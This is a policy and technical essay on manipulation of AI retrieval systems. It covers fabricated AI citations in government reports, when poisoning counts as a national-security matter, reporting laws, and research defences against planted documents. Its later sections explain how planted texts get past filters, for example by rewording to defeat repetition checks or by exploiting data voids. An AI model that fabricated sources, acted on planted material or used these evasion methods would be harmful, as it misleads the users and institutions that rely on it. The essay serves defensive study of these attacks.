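In October and November 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two reports with faulty sources. In one, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which drew on reporting by Der Spiegel. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found that links didn't work. One supposed Microsoft web address contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which suggested that a language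 model had made up the address. ENISA took responsibility, blamed human errors and said it had allowed AI to make minor editorial revisions.

In the October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) thank national liaison officers, a network of incident response teams and the agency's industry partners for their "feedback and validation". The log at the end shows that ENISA edited the references in December and again in January.

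South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*. News24 then discovered that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist, ITWeb reported. George counts at least six fabricated citations out of 67. By 27 April, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had withdrawn the draft, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified.

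George's other case is the US government's Make Our Children Healthy Again assessment, which cited studies that didn't exist and misattributed others. The Washington Post found that dozens of the assessment's footnotes contained a marker typical of citations generated with OpenAI's software.

George writes that all three institutions based their documents partly on nonexistent research. This may be an overstatement for ENISA, because a broken link can be a wrong address for a real source. A sentence with a false footnote may also still be true, and the policy might have been the same without the footnote.

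These references were errors, not attacks, but reviewers missed them even though they were easy to catch. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined the ENISA reports, said a single click would have been enough. Clicking the link would not expose a planted document, because the link works and the page contains the claim. A reviewer would have to find out who published the page and whether any independent source supports the claim, which takes longer and may require expert knowledge.

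George wants governments to check every reference in AI-assisted reports before publication, mostly with automated tools, and to use AI tools that answer from retrieved, linkable sources instead of citing from memory. Both measures would probably have prevented most of these errors. Neither is enough to protect against a planted document, and the second makes the integrity of the retrieved sources more important.

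Outsiders found the false references because the documents were public and had footnotes to check. Far fewer people see a classified threat assessment or an answer from a utility's maintenance assistant. George adds that a US appeals court vacated an order that relied on nonexistent cases, but officials may act on a threat assessment before anyone checks it. As of July 2026, George knew of no public case in which AI-generated citations had undermined a nuclear assessment.

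## When does manipulated retrieval become a national security matter?

Manipulated retrieval can lead to a wrong dose, a smeared candidate or an overheated pump, but most harms are not national security matters. Governments use that label when the damage falls on something the country can't do without, such as its water supply, or when a foreign power is behind it. The classification affects which agency responds, what powers it has and whether anyone must report the case.

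### Damage to an essential function

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress defined critical infrastructure as "systems and assets", physical or virtual, so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, public health or safety. The definition is still law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) confirms, and later statutes often borrow it.

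The statute's wording fits a bombed dam better than a misled AI system, because an assistant that retrieves a forged bulletin is neither disabled nor destroyed. The forgery counts under the statute only if it eventually disables something else.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a second definition that fits better. Its *National Critical Functions* describes functions of government and business so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have the same debilitating effect. "Corruption" can plausibly describe a service that keeps running on false information. CISA's *National Critical Functions Set*, published in 2019, lists 55 of these functions, including supplying water, generating electricity, conducting elections, managing emergencies and providing internet-based content and information services.

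This second definition has less legal force. The functions are a planning framework, and performing one does not by itself give an organisation any duties. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described CISA as using the functions. But a 2025 executive order had called for state and local governments to take over more emergency preparation, and the policy documents meant to carry out the order had not appeared by March 2026.

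Both definitions cover any debilitating damage, whether a flood, a careless engineer or a hostile state caused it. Neither sets a numerical threshold for "debilitating". In practice, after 2009, the Department of Homeland Security judged candidates for its list of critical assets by deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and effects on national security.

### A foreign hand

France set up an agency called Viginum in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. In its report on 2024, Viginum (2025) lists four criteria, all of which a case must meet:

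1. A foreign state or a foreign non-state entity is involved, directly or indirectly.
2. The content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
3. Someone spreads it, or means to spread it, artificially or automatically, on a massive scale and deliberately.
4. It could harm the fundamental interests of the nation, which in French criminal law include its security, its institutions and the essential parts of its economic potential.

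The criteria come from a 2021 decree, which a new decree replaced in February 2026. In March, Nicolas Roche, who heads the government secretariat that oversees Viginum, told a parliamentary committee that the fundamentals were unchanged, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026). The main change was to remove a rule that let Viginum collect posts only from platforms with more than five million monthly visitors in France, because some operations start on smaller platforms. In 2024, the rule limited Viginum to 16 named services, including Google Search and Bing but no chatbots.

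Roche also considered artificial spread and gravity the most important criteria, and falsity less important, because Viginum is not meant to be a "ministry of truth". This ranking makes sense on social media, where a network of fake accounts is easier to prove than a lie and less contentious to act against.

The third criterion works less well for retrieval. The Pravda network, which Viginum calls Portal Kombat, does publish on a massive scale, but in a data void a single page can be enough to mislead an AI system, and a single page wouldn't count as massive. Some campaigns also spread without any artificial help. In May, a French foreign ministry official described posts in English-speaking Africa that accused France of planning coups before a summit in Nairobi. The accounts were genuine and used no artificial amplification, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026).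 The ministry regards the posts as hostile manipulation, but they wouldn't meet the criterion.

Foreign involvement doesn't imply that a hostile government is responsible either. In December 2025, an AI-generated video of a supposed coup in France drew more than 17 million views. Its maker, a young Burkinabè, was advertising a video-making service. Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told the same hearing that interference for profit had grown enormously within a year.

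### A test from the two definitions

Put together, the American and French definitions suggest five questions to ask about any case of manipulated retrieval.

- **Actor and intent.** Who planted the material, and what did they want?
- **Function.** Which essential function, if any, depends on the answer?
- **Shared reliance.** How many people or operators rely on the same source?
- **Severity.** What is the worst that could plausibly follow?
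- **Time to correction.** How long will the falsehood last, and will people have acted by then?

A local failure can become a national one when many operators rely on the same equipment and information. Suppose that forty water utilities use the same model of pump and download bulletins from the same supplier. If one utility loses its pump, a neighbour may lend it a spare, but the spares will run out if a false bulletin makes all forty pumps fail in the same month.

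Time matters for a similar reason. The number of people who act on a false answer is roughly:

N ≈ r × s × a × T

Here r is the number of relevant questions people ask per day, s is the share of answers that contain the falsehood, a is the share of people receiving those answers who act on it, and T is the number of days until someone corrects it. If people ask 2,000 questions a day, half the answers contain the falsehood, and a tenth of the people who receive those answers act on it, then 100 people act on it before a correction that takes one day, and 3,000 before one that takes 30 days. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Outsiders rarely know r, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

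A correction also can't help someone whose decision is final. A shopper can return a product, but a voter can't take back a ballot.

A reasonable rule is to treat manipulated retrieval as a national security matter when it could seriously damage an essential function before anyone corrects it, whoever is responsible. Foreign involvement is a good reason to investigate early, because the same actor may try again at a worse moment, but it doesn't make a case a national security matter by itself, even under the French criteria. As Roche told the committee, much of what happens online doesn't threaten the nation's fundamental interests.

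### Four cases

The table applies the test to the BBC reporter's invented hot-dog contest, the promotional prompts that Microsoft found, the fake video about James Talarico and the hypothetical pump bulletin. Viginum protects only French interests, so the "foreign hand" row shows how its criteria would apply if another country adopted them.

| | Hot-dog page | Memory prompts | Talarico video | Pump bulletin |
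|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and intent | A reporter, to show a weakness | 31 companies, to sell | Probably Storm-1516, to hurt a candidate | Unspecified, to cause damage |
| Function | None | Health or financial services, at most | An election, through voters' beliefs | Water supply |
| Shared reliance | Anyone who asked an odd question | Unknown number of users | Unknown number of voters | One utility, or all the supplier's customers |
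| Severity | Trivial | A biased purchase | Votes cast on a false belief | From a repair bill to a town without water |
| Time to correction | Long, as debunking repeated the claim | Until the user deletes the note | Days, with voting under way | Possibly months |
| Security matter by function? | No | No, on present evidence | Disputed | Yes, if many people lose water |
| Security matter by foreign hand? | No | No | Yes, if the attribution is right | Probably not, even if a state did it |

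The hot-dog page fails every part of the test, but other uses of the same technique could pass it and can deserve a security agency's attention. Suppose that during a flood, someone publishes a page that sends people to a shelter that doesn't exist. The method and the number of pages are the same, but the function affected and the severity are different. Emergencies, like other breaking news, also tend to create data voids.

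The memory prompts could meet several of the French criteria, but not the one on gravity. They were deliberate, and some of their claims may have been misleading. Some of the companies may also be foreign, and a foreign company is a non-state entity. But a biased recommendation does not seriously threaten a nation's fundamental interests. That could change if the same note were saved in the assistants of many officials who buy software for a government, but Microsoft reported no such case.

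The two routes give different results for the Talarico video. The content was false, the target was a US Senate election, and researchers linked the video to a Russian operation. Dhiver told the May hearing that Storm-1516 had carried out more than 200 actions against French interests in two years. France also counts operations that achieve little. Roche reported that Viginum had detected at least four large operations around the March 2026 municipal elections, which had very little visibility or impact. By that standard, the Talarico video would count even if no chatbot had repeated it.

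But election officials in Texas could still register voters, open polling places and count ballots, so the function of conducting elections was intact in the narrow sense. A chatbot that gave voters the wrong date or polling place would damage that function directly. Whether a lie about a candidate also damages it depends on whether conducting an election includes giving voters a fair chance to judge the candidates.

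The function route and the French decree disagree in the opposite way about the altered bulletin. The bulletin could leave people without water, so the function route covers it, at least if the utility has no spare pump or many utilities make the same mistake. But the decree concerns falsehoods spread on a massive scale through an online service open to the public, according to its text as quoted at an earlier Assemblée nationale hearing. One forged file in a private archive doesn't fit, even if a foreign intelligence service wrote it. French authorities would presumably treat it as sabotage or a cyberattack, which other agencies handle, so each agency might assume the case belongs to another.

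### Dormant threat or exaggerated one?

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) makes the most developed case for treating data poisoning as a security threat. The Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli research institute, published it with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry. Hershkovitz uses the term broadly, to cover manipulation of training data, ready-made models and the collections that AI systems retrieve from.

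A conventional cyberattack usually requires access to a protected system, and an influence campaign usually requires people to read persuasive content. Poisoning requires neither, because the attacker leaves false material where an institution will pick it up in its ordinary work. A team watching for intrusions and a team watching for propaganda may therefore both miss it. The material can also have no effect until a crisis, so a state can plant it in peacetime. And because human analysts and AI systems both draw on Wikipedia and scientific papers, a person checking an AI system's output may be relying on the same corrupted source.

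The last point is strong. It is a much larger version of the problem at the utility, where three reviewers all look up a limit in one archive. The BBC test also supports the claim that no breach is necessary.

Manipulated retrieval can work without anyone reading the planted page, but someone still has to believe the AI's answer, unless an AI agent acts on it without human approval.

A forged bulletin can lie dormant until somebody asks about that pump, but an attacker who waits for a crisis can't be sure that the falsehood will still work by then. In the meantime, the supplier may issue a new bulletin, the utility may change its search system, or a newer model may weigh the documents differently.

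The cases Hershkovitz cites also don't fully support the conclusion that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write offensive posts in 2016, which embarrassed the company. Researchers showed that attacks on Wikipedia and on LAION, a collection of links to images, were feasible. The corrupted data on the blood thinner warfarin also came from a research study. The Pravda network has certainly placed falsehoods where AI systems find them. People do contaminate sources, but none of the four cases shows a planted falsehood surfacing in a crisis or disabling an essential service.

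With or without such a case, Hershkovitz advises governments to assume that some poisoning will occur, and to run exercises to find out how analysts and decision-makers behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable.

In OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must*, the intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello calls for the US to treat information integrity as a strategic national asset and protect it as urgently as critical infrastructure. Iasiello argues that manipulating information suits states because it is cheap, hard to attribute and usable in both peace and war. The examples are a security analyst misled by false threat reports, a programmer who copies bad code from a poisoned repository and a bank that invests on the basis of tainted market analysis. Iasiello calls them notional, so they don't show how likely such harm is. The essay also contrasts poisoned information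 with malware, which generally leaves a digital trace. A planted document can itself serve as a trace, however, if the system logs what it retrieved.

Roche, who shares some of this concern, told the committee that the manipulation of AI models themselves is a deeper problem than deepfakes, which are not so hard to detect.

Alyukov and colleagues, however, found little sign of successful grooming, and they argue that alarm about it does harm beyond lowering trust in accurate news. They cite research showing that moral panic about disinformation can increase support for repressive policies. Such panic can also distract from more common uses of AI by hostile actors, such as writing phishing messages and adapting malware.

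Operation Overload, which Viginum tracks as Matriochka, plants fakes and then asks journalists and fact-checkers to investigate them. Viginum counted several hundred targeted accounts in more than 60 countries and thinks the campaign is probably meant to overwhelm fact-checkers. A security agency that opened a case for every false chatbot answer would be easy to overwhelm in the same way.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because they address different situations. Alyukov and colleagues studied how often chatbots repeat propaganda when people ask about it under ordinary conditions, while Hershkovitz is concerned with the worst case. Failure in one answer out of twenty would be tolerable for most questions about the news but not for a valve in a nuclear plant. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues doesn't cover a crisis, when reliable pages are scarce and many people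 ask the same question at once, and Hershkovitz's study doesn't establish how likely a crisis involving a planted falsehood is. Given these gaps, the best guide to how much protection a system needs is how much harm a failure in its function would cause.

Weak attribution is another reason to start from the function. Viginum detected 259 inauthentic phenomena in 2024 and linked 174 of them, about two thirds, to foreign interference. Even identifying who ran an operation may not show who was behind it. During the 2026 municipal elections, Viginum found that a private company based in Israel had run a network of websites and accounts against the French left-wing party LFI. It could not establish from open sources who had paid for the operation or which country the clients were in. If they were French, a foreign company was interfering in a French election for French clients.

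A planted document gives investigators even less evidence than a network of accounts, since it may be a single page or comment. Identifying who wrote it could take months, if it ever happens, but it is usually clear on the first day which function depends on the document and how heavily.

### Is public information infrastructure?

Iasiello's proposal raises a wider dispute over whether information should be protected as critical infrastructure. If a pumping station deserves that protection, there is no obvious reason to deny it to the information people rely on in a flood.

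CISA's list gives some support to the broad view because it includes content and information services, elections and education. AI summaries strengthen the case, since they show one system's answer to everyone who uses a search engine. A false evacuation route could kill as many people as a failed pump, even though the fault is in the content and not the equipment.

One practical objection is that a label applied to everything doesn't help anyone set priorities. Auburn University (2025) argues that the US has widened the term "critical infrastructure" over thirty years until it has lost much of its strategic value. The Congressional Research Service reports that after the Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate critical assets, the national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A stricter list had 1,404 entries by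 May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier, but CISA and others still told government auditors that it was of little use. A category that included all public information would be far harder to manage than the 2006 database.

There is also an objection of principle to protecting public information, because someone has to decide which claims are true, and a government with that power can abuse it. Protecting a pump doesn't raise this problem, since almost everyone agrees on what keeping it running looks like. CISA's own list of critical functions includes preserving constitutional rights, so an agency that policed speech to protect one function could damage another.

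A narrower category, limited to questions that an official body is responsible for answering correctly, avoids most of this. Election offices are responsible for information about polling places, civil protection agencies for evacuation routes, and medicines regulators for doses. A government can protect those answers without ruling on political claims, because it already publishes them. This category would exclude most of the Talarico case, which many people will find unsatisfying, but including it would mean letting a security agency decide what voters may hear about a candidate.

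France, by contrast, treats public debate itself as something to defend. Its 2026 strategy, SGDSN's *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l'information*, aims to involve digital platforms and AI services in protecting that debate. Its focus on foreign actors and artificial spread is meant to keep the state out of arguments between French citizens, but it also means the strategy can miss a single planted page.

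### Who would have to report it?

An agency can act on a manipulation only if it learns of it. Reporting laws mostly grew out of concern about hacking, but manipulating the sources an AI system retrieves may not involve any hacking.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | Covered organisations in 16 critical sectors | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom |
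| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | An incident with a significant impact on their services | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, or 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | The largest platforms and search engines | No single event | Yearly risk assessment |

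The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

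The proposed rule could cover some manipulations that involve no break-in. Under the Act, a cyber incident is an event that actually jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information on a computer system. The proposed rule adds that the effect must be substantial. Only one of the four kinds of effect it lists depends on unauthorised access. Another, a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems, would describe a pump failure caused by a forged bulletin.

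Several limits could keep such an incident from being reported. The 72-hour deadline runs from when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so it does not begin if a utility mistakes the forgery for an outdated bulletin. If staff catch the forgery before anyone uses it, there is no substantial effect to report. The proposal also covers only water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, which leaves out many of the small authorities with the fewest checks. The rule is even less likely to cover false answers given to the public, because someone who publishes a misleading page on their own website alters no information without authority, and a search engine that indexes the page is working as its owner intended.

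The final rule may be narrower. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records complaints that the proposed definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports. According to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), the town halls CISA held in June to gather more views may indicate how it will settle such questions. The complaint is fair, but a low-impact report, such as one about a forged bulletin that harmed nobody, could still warn other utilities.

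Organisations can already report incidents voluntarily. On 9 November, CISA introduced a form that asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. A bulletin emailed in a supplier's name is social engineering, but none of the four categories fits a false page that turns up in search results very well.

In the EU, the NIS2 directive comes closest to covering the altered bulletin. Its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the authenticity or integrity of stored data, even if nobody broke in, so a forged file in a water company's archive arguably qualifies. The company must report an incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption, which is a lower bar than the American proposal. A forgery caught in time would probably be a near miss, which companies may report but don't have to. NIS2 also takes effect through national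 laws, which several countries were late in passing, and it exempts most small organisations.

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system rather than the archive it searches. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody broke into a computer system. But in the water supply, an AI system is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component, and an assistant that looks up manuals for a technician probably doesn't. Damage to a pump that the utility can repair may not count as an irreversible disruption either. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

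Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to report serious incidents. They would have to report a chatbot's repetition of a lie about a European candidate only if the answer led to one of the listed harms, such as serious damage to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. That would be hard to show for a single false answer.

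The Digital Services Act is the only one of these laws that would directly address a case like the Talarico video if it happened in Europe. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections, civic debate and public security, including risks from deliberate manipulation of their services. Google Search and Bing are both on the Commission's list, so their assessments should cover the AI summaries in their results. A chatbot that isn't part of a listed service has these duties only if the Commission adds it to the list. The assessment is yearly, so neither Google nor Microsoft would have to notify anyone on the day its AI repeated a false accusation.

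None of these laws would reliably lead anyone to connect the cases at the forty utilities. Each utility would see one odd bulletin, and most would have no duty to report it until a pump failed. CISA hopes better reports will help it connect events that otherwise look like separate incidents, but for that to work here, at least two of the utilities would have to report voluntarily.

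## Can a system detect or outvote planted documents?

A utility can report a forged bulletin only after someone notices it, and the assistant's answer gives the technician no hint that anything is wrong. Researchers have looked for ways to catch planted documents automatically, or to get the right answer despite them. Their methods act during the search, between the search and the model, while the model answers, or after the answer is sent. Most did well in their inventors' tests, but an October 2026 study found that many of these tests were easier than they looked, and even an accurate detector performs poorly when planted documents are rare.

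### Making planted text harder to fetch

Some attackers want a system to retrieve a document that has nothing to do with the question. A seller, for example, may want a product to appear in unrelated searches. The attacker adds words that move the document's vector closer to the question's vector. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, proposed two ways to weaken the effect of those words.

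RAGPart cuts each document into pieces, for example five, and computes a vector for each piece. It then averages the vectors in every group of three pieces, which gives ten vectors for the document. The system searches with all ten and keeps the documents that come up most often. This works because retrievers tend to give part of a document a vector similar to that of the whole. If the attacker's words are in only one or two pieces, averaging dilutes them.

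RAGMask first fetches more documents than it needs. It then hides a few words at a time in each document and measures how far the document's similarity to the question falls. A large drop suggests those words were the reason the search found the document, so RAGMask deletes them and ranks the documents again.

The researchers tested both methods on Natural Questions and on a smaller set of financial questions. They added text to irrelevant documents so the system would retrieve them. They counted an attack as successful if the system retrieved at least one of these documents, whatever the model would have answered. The table gives results on Natural Questions for an attack that adds the question to the document.

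| Retriever | Planted text fetched: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Relevant document found: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 3% | 4% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 68% | 0% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 73% | 0% | 9% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 63% | 2% | 4% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also made the system miss many genuine documents. On average, the share of questions for which the system found a relevant document fell from 74% to 49% with RAGPart and to 61% with RAGMask. These drops seem too large to call minimal, as Pathmanathan and colleagues do. The two sets of RAGMask results use different mask lengths, so they may not come from the same system.

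A test on the financial questions shows the trade-off more clearly because the mask length stayed the same. A strict setting of RAGMask cut successful attacks from 95% to 7%, but the share of questions with a relevant document also fell, from 74% to 66%. With a lenient setting, no relevant documents were lost, but 49% of attacks still succeeded.

Neither method is meant to stop an on-topic false document. The researchers' example is a page stating that the capital of France is Berlin, which matches the question as well as a page naming Paris does when a retriever compares them. The forged drug leaflet and the altered pump bulletin would get through for the same reason.

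### Scoring what the search returned

A filter examines the retrieved passages and discards suspicious ones before the model reads them. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three:

- A clustering filter computes new vectors for the retrieved passages with a second model, sorts the passages into three groups by similarity and keeps only the largest group.
- A repetition filter discards any passage whose opening words closely repeat the question.
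- A consistency filter has a language model answer the question from memory, then discards passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless they show evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

The default version runs the clustering and repetition filters on every question and the consistency filter only when those two disagree. The researchers tested it with GPT-3.5 and five planted texts per question, made with PoisonedRAG's method. The attack success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO.

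Nearly all of the gain on Natural Questions came from the repetition filter, which cut the attack's success rate to 4% on its own, compared with 33% for the clustering filter alone. PoisonedRAG puts the question at the start of every planted text, and an attacker who knows about the filter can reword it. When Bin Munir and colleagues did this, almost all the planted texts still reached the top 50, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time against the clustering and repetition filters. Running the consistency filter on every passage lowered the rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

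The consistency filter relies only on what the model learned in training. On ten questions about later events, it kept every passage. That is sensible, but it means the filter can't help with a clinic's latest guideline or a bulletin that wasn't in the training data. It may also keep forged passages presented as updates, like those in CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, though the researchers didn't test it against those attacks. The clustering filter needs many passages to sort. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

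Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, instead looked at how each passage affects the answer. They first trained the retriever on pairs of genuine and falsified passages so that it would rank the falsified ones lower. They then added a filter that has the model answer once with all five passages and five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. Passage i gets the score

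A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔH_i)

Here s_i is the similarity between the answer without passage i and the answer with all five passages, and ΔH_i is how much the model's uncertainty falls when passage i is removed. The filter discards the passage with the highest score. If the clinic's assistant answers 20 milligrams with a forged leaflet and 10 without it, the leaflet gets a high score.

On Natural Questions, with one document in ten falsified, the attack succeeded 10.1% of the time with no defence, 7.2% with the trained retriever and 0% with the filter. But the attack was weak even without a defence. The researchers had a language model write the false passages and did not test the filter against PoisonedRAG. Each result is also based on only 33 to 190 questions that the attacker could have affected.

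Kumar and colleagues describe cases where the filter fails. If two forged leaflets both list 20, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither stands out. The filter can also discard a genuine document if it is the only one supporting the answer. If the rare drug's one good leaflet leads the model to answer 10 despite a forgery, removing that leaflet would change the answer, so it may get the highest score.

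### Outvoting the planted documents

With voting, a system doesn't have to identify the planted documents. It answers the question from each document separately and returns the answer with the most votes, so a planted document controls only one vote and can't influence how the model reads the others.

In its simplest form, voting comes with a guarantee. Suppose n₁ documents support the leading answer and n₂ support the runner-up, and an attacker replaces m of the documents. At worst, all m supported the leader before and support the runner-up now:

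leader: n₁ − m votes
runner-up: n₂ + m votes

The leader still wins if n₁ − m > n₂ + m, which is the same as

n₁ − n₂ > 2m

The 2 is there because each replacement takes a vote from one answer and gives it to another. Any other answer starts with no more votes than the runner-up, so the attacker gains nothing by backing it instead.

Suppose the clinic's system retrieves ten documents on the common drug. Eight give the correct dose of 10 milligrams, one gives 20 and one gives no dose, so the correct dose leads by 7 votes. If the attacker replaces three of those eight with documents that give the false dose of 20, 2m is 6 and the correct dose still wins by 5 votes to 4. If the attacker replaces four, 2m is 8 and the false dose wins by 5 votes to 4. The guarantee, which no filter offers, holds whatever the planted documents say and even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

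Attackers more often add documents than replace them. If the system retrieves a fixed number, each addition pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine document. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts votes only among the remaining genuine documents, and its guarantee holds if the lead among them is larger than m. In the clinic, four planted documents might push out four that say 10, leaving a vote of 4 to 1. The lead is then only 3, so the guarantee fails. If they instead push out the document that says 20, the one with no dose and two that say 10, the remaining vote is 6 to 0, and the correct dose beats the four planted documents 6 to 4.

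Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, because it would count "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" as different answers. The researchers' system, RobustRAG, handles free text in two ways. One version collects keywords from the separate answers, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. The other builds the answer one token at a time, adding up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token when it reads each document separately. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a single planted document can raise a token's total by at most 1.

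The researchers tested RobustRAG on ten Google results per question and assumed that one was malicious, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. With two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, they could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers. They also ran real attacks on the short-answer questions, using both false claims and injected instructions. The attacks succeeded 37% to 97% of the time against an ordinary system and 3% to 15% of the time against RobustRAG.

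The guarantee gives no protection in a data void. The lead n₁ − n₂ can't be larger than n₁, so the leading answer needs at least three supporting documents to withstand even one replacement. Only one genuine document gives the rare drug's dose, so one added forgery ties the vote and two win it. In the BBC reporter's hot-dog test, the invented page would have won by 1 vote to 0. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that unless useful genuine passages outnumber the malicious ones, even a person relying on the same passages couldn't give an accurate answer.

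Well-documented subjects can have the same problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked Natural Questions and found that most queries had too few supporting texts to guarantee the answer if a single text was replaced. Retrieving more texts helps only if they contain the answer. RobustRAG's results improved less beyond ten passages because the lower-ranked ones added little.

The system also counts votes by document rather than by independent source, so each Pravda site that carries the same story adds another vote unless the system groups copies together.

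### Tracing an answer to its source

Other methods look for the documents responsible for a particular answer. In RAGForensics, a language model does this after someone doubts an answer, checking the retrieved texts for those that would produce it. This can help an operator clean up an archive and preserve evidence, but only once somebody is suspicious, which with the altered pump bulletin might be months later, when a bearing overheats.

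Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, do the tracing before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in the retrieved passages affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same influential term appears in several passages, TRACE repeats the measurement with that term as the target, and raises an alarm if influential tokens again recur across passages. The operator also learns the term, which is often the answer the attacker wanted the system to give.

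In a comparison on three models with PoisonedRAG's planted texts, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of the attacks and took 1 to 9 seconds per question. Chen and colleagues also ran their own version of RAGForensics, which detected 85% to 99% and took 5 to 17 seconds.

TRACE achieved those detection rates at a sensitive setting. At a more balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of unattacked questions. The false-alarm rate was 39% in 17 cases the researchers assembled in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. Agreement between documents strengthens the result of a vote, but it makes TRACE more likely to raise an alarm because TRACE can't distinguish honest agreement from coordinated forgery. TRACE would also probably miss an attack that uses only one planted text, since it looks for influential terms that several passages share.

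### Why high benchmark scores can mislead

A detector usually gives each document a score, and the system blocks documents that score above a chosen threshold. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted document scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

A detector can have a perfect AUROC and still miss every planted document, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for blocking. Suppose that in a benchmark, genuine documents score below 0.1 and planted ones above 0.9. The developer sets the threshold at 0.5, and the detector blocks every planted document. An attacker then words the planted documents differently, and they score between 0.2 and 0.3. The AUROC is still 1 because they score higher than every genuine document, but the detector no longer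 blocks any of them.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that much the same thing can happen to real detectors. Pushkal Kumar also builds such defences, and was first author of the RAGuard study on leaving out one passage at a time. They surveyed 21 published evaluations and tested ten detectors, including three versions of their own, on general, medical, financial and legal documents.

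The survey found planted texts that were easy to spot for reasons unrelated to their false content. At least eight evaluations used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do. In five others, the planted texts could be recognised by their length or repetition. In one of these, every genuine passage was 100 words long and the planted ones were 119 to 162, so a detector could have separated them almost perfectly by counting words. Twelve evaluations did not report how many genuine documents the defence would block at the setting it used.

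Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the repeated question mattered by deleting it from PoisonedRAG's own texts and changing nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the texts, so the deletion did little to hinder the attacker.

| Detector | Planted texts missed, with the question | Planted texts missed, question deleted | Genuine texts blocked, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' filter | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% |
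| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own, fixed threshold | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% |
| Looking only for the question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% |

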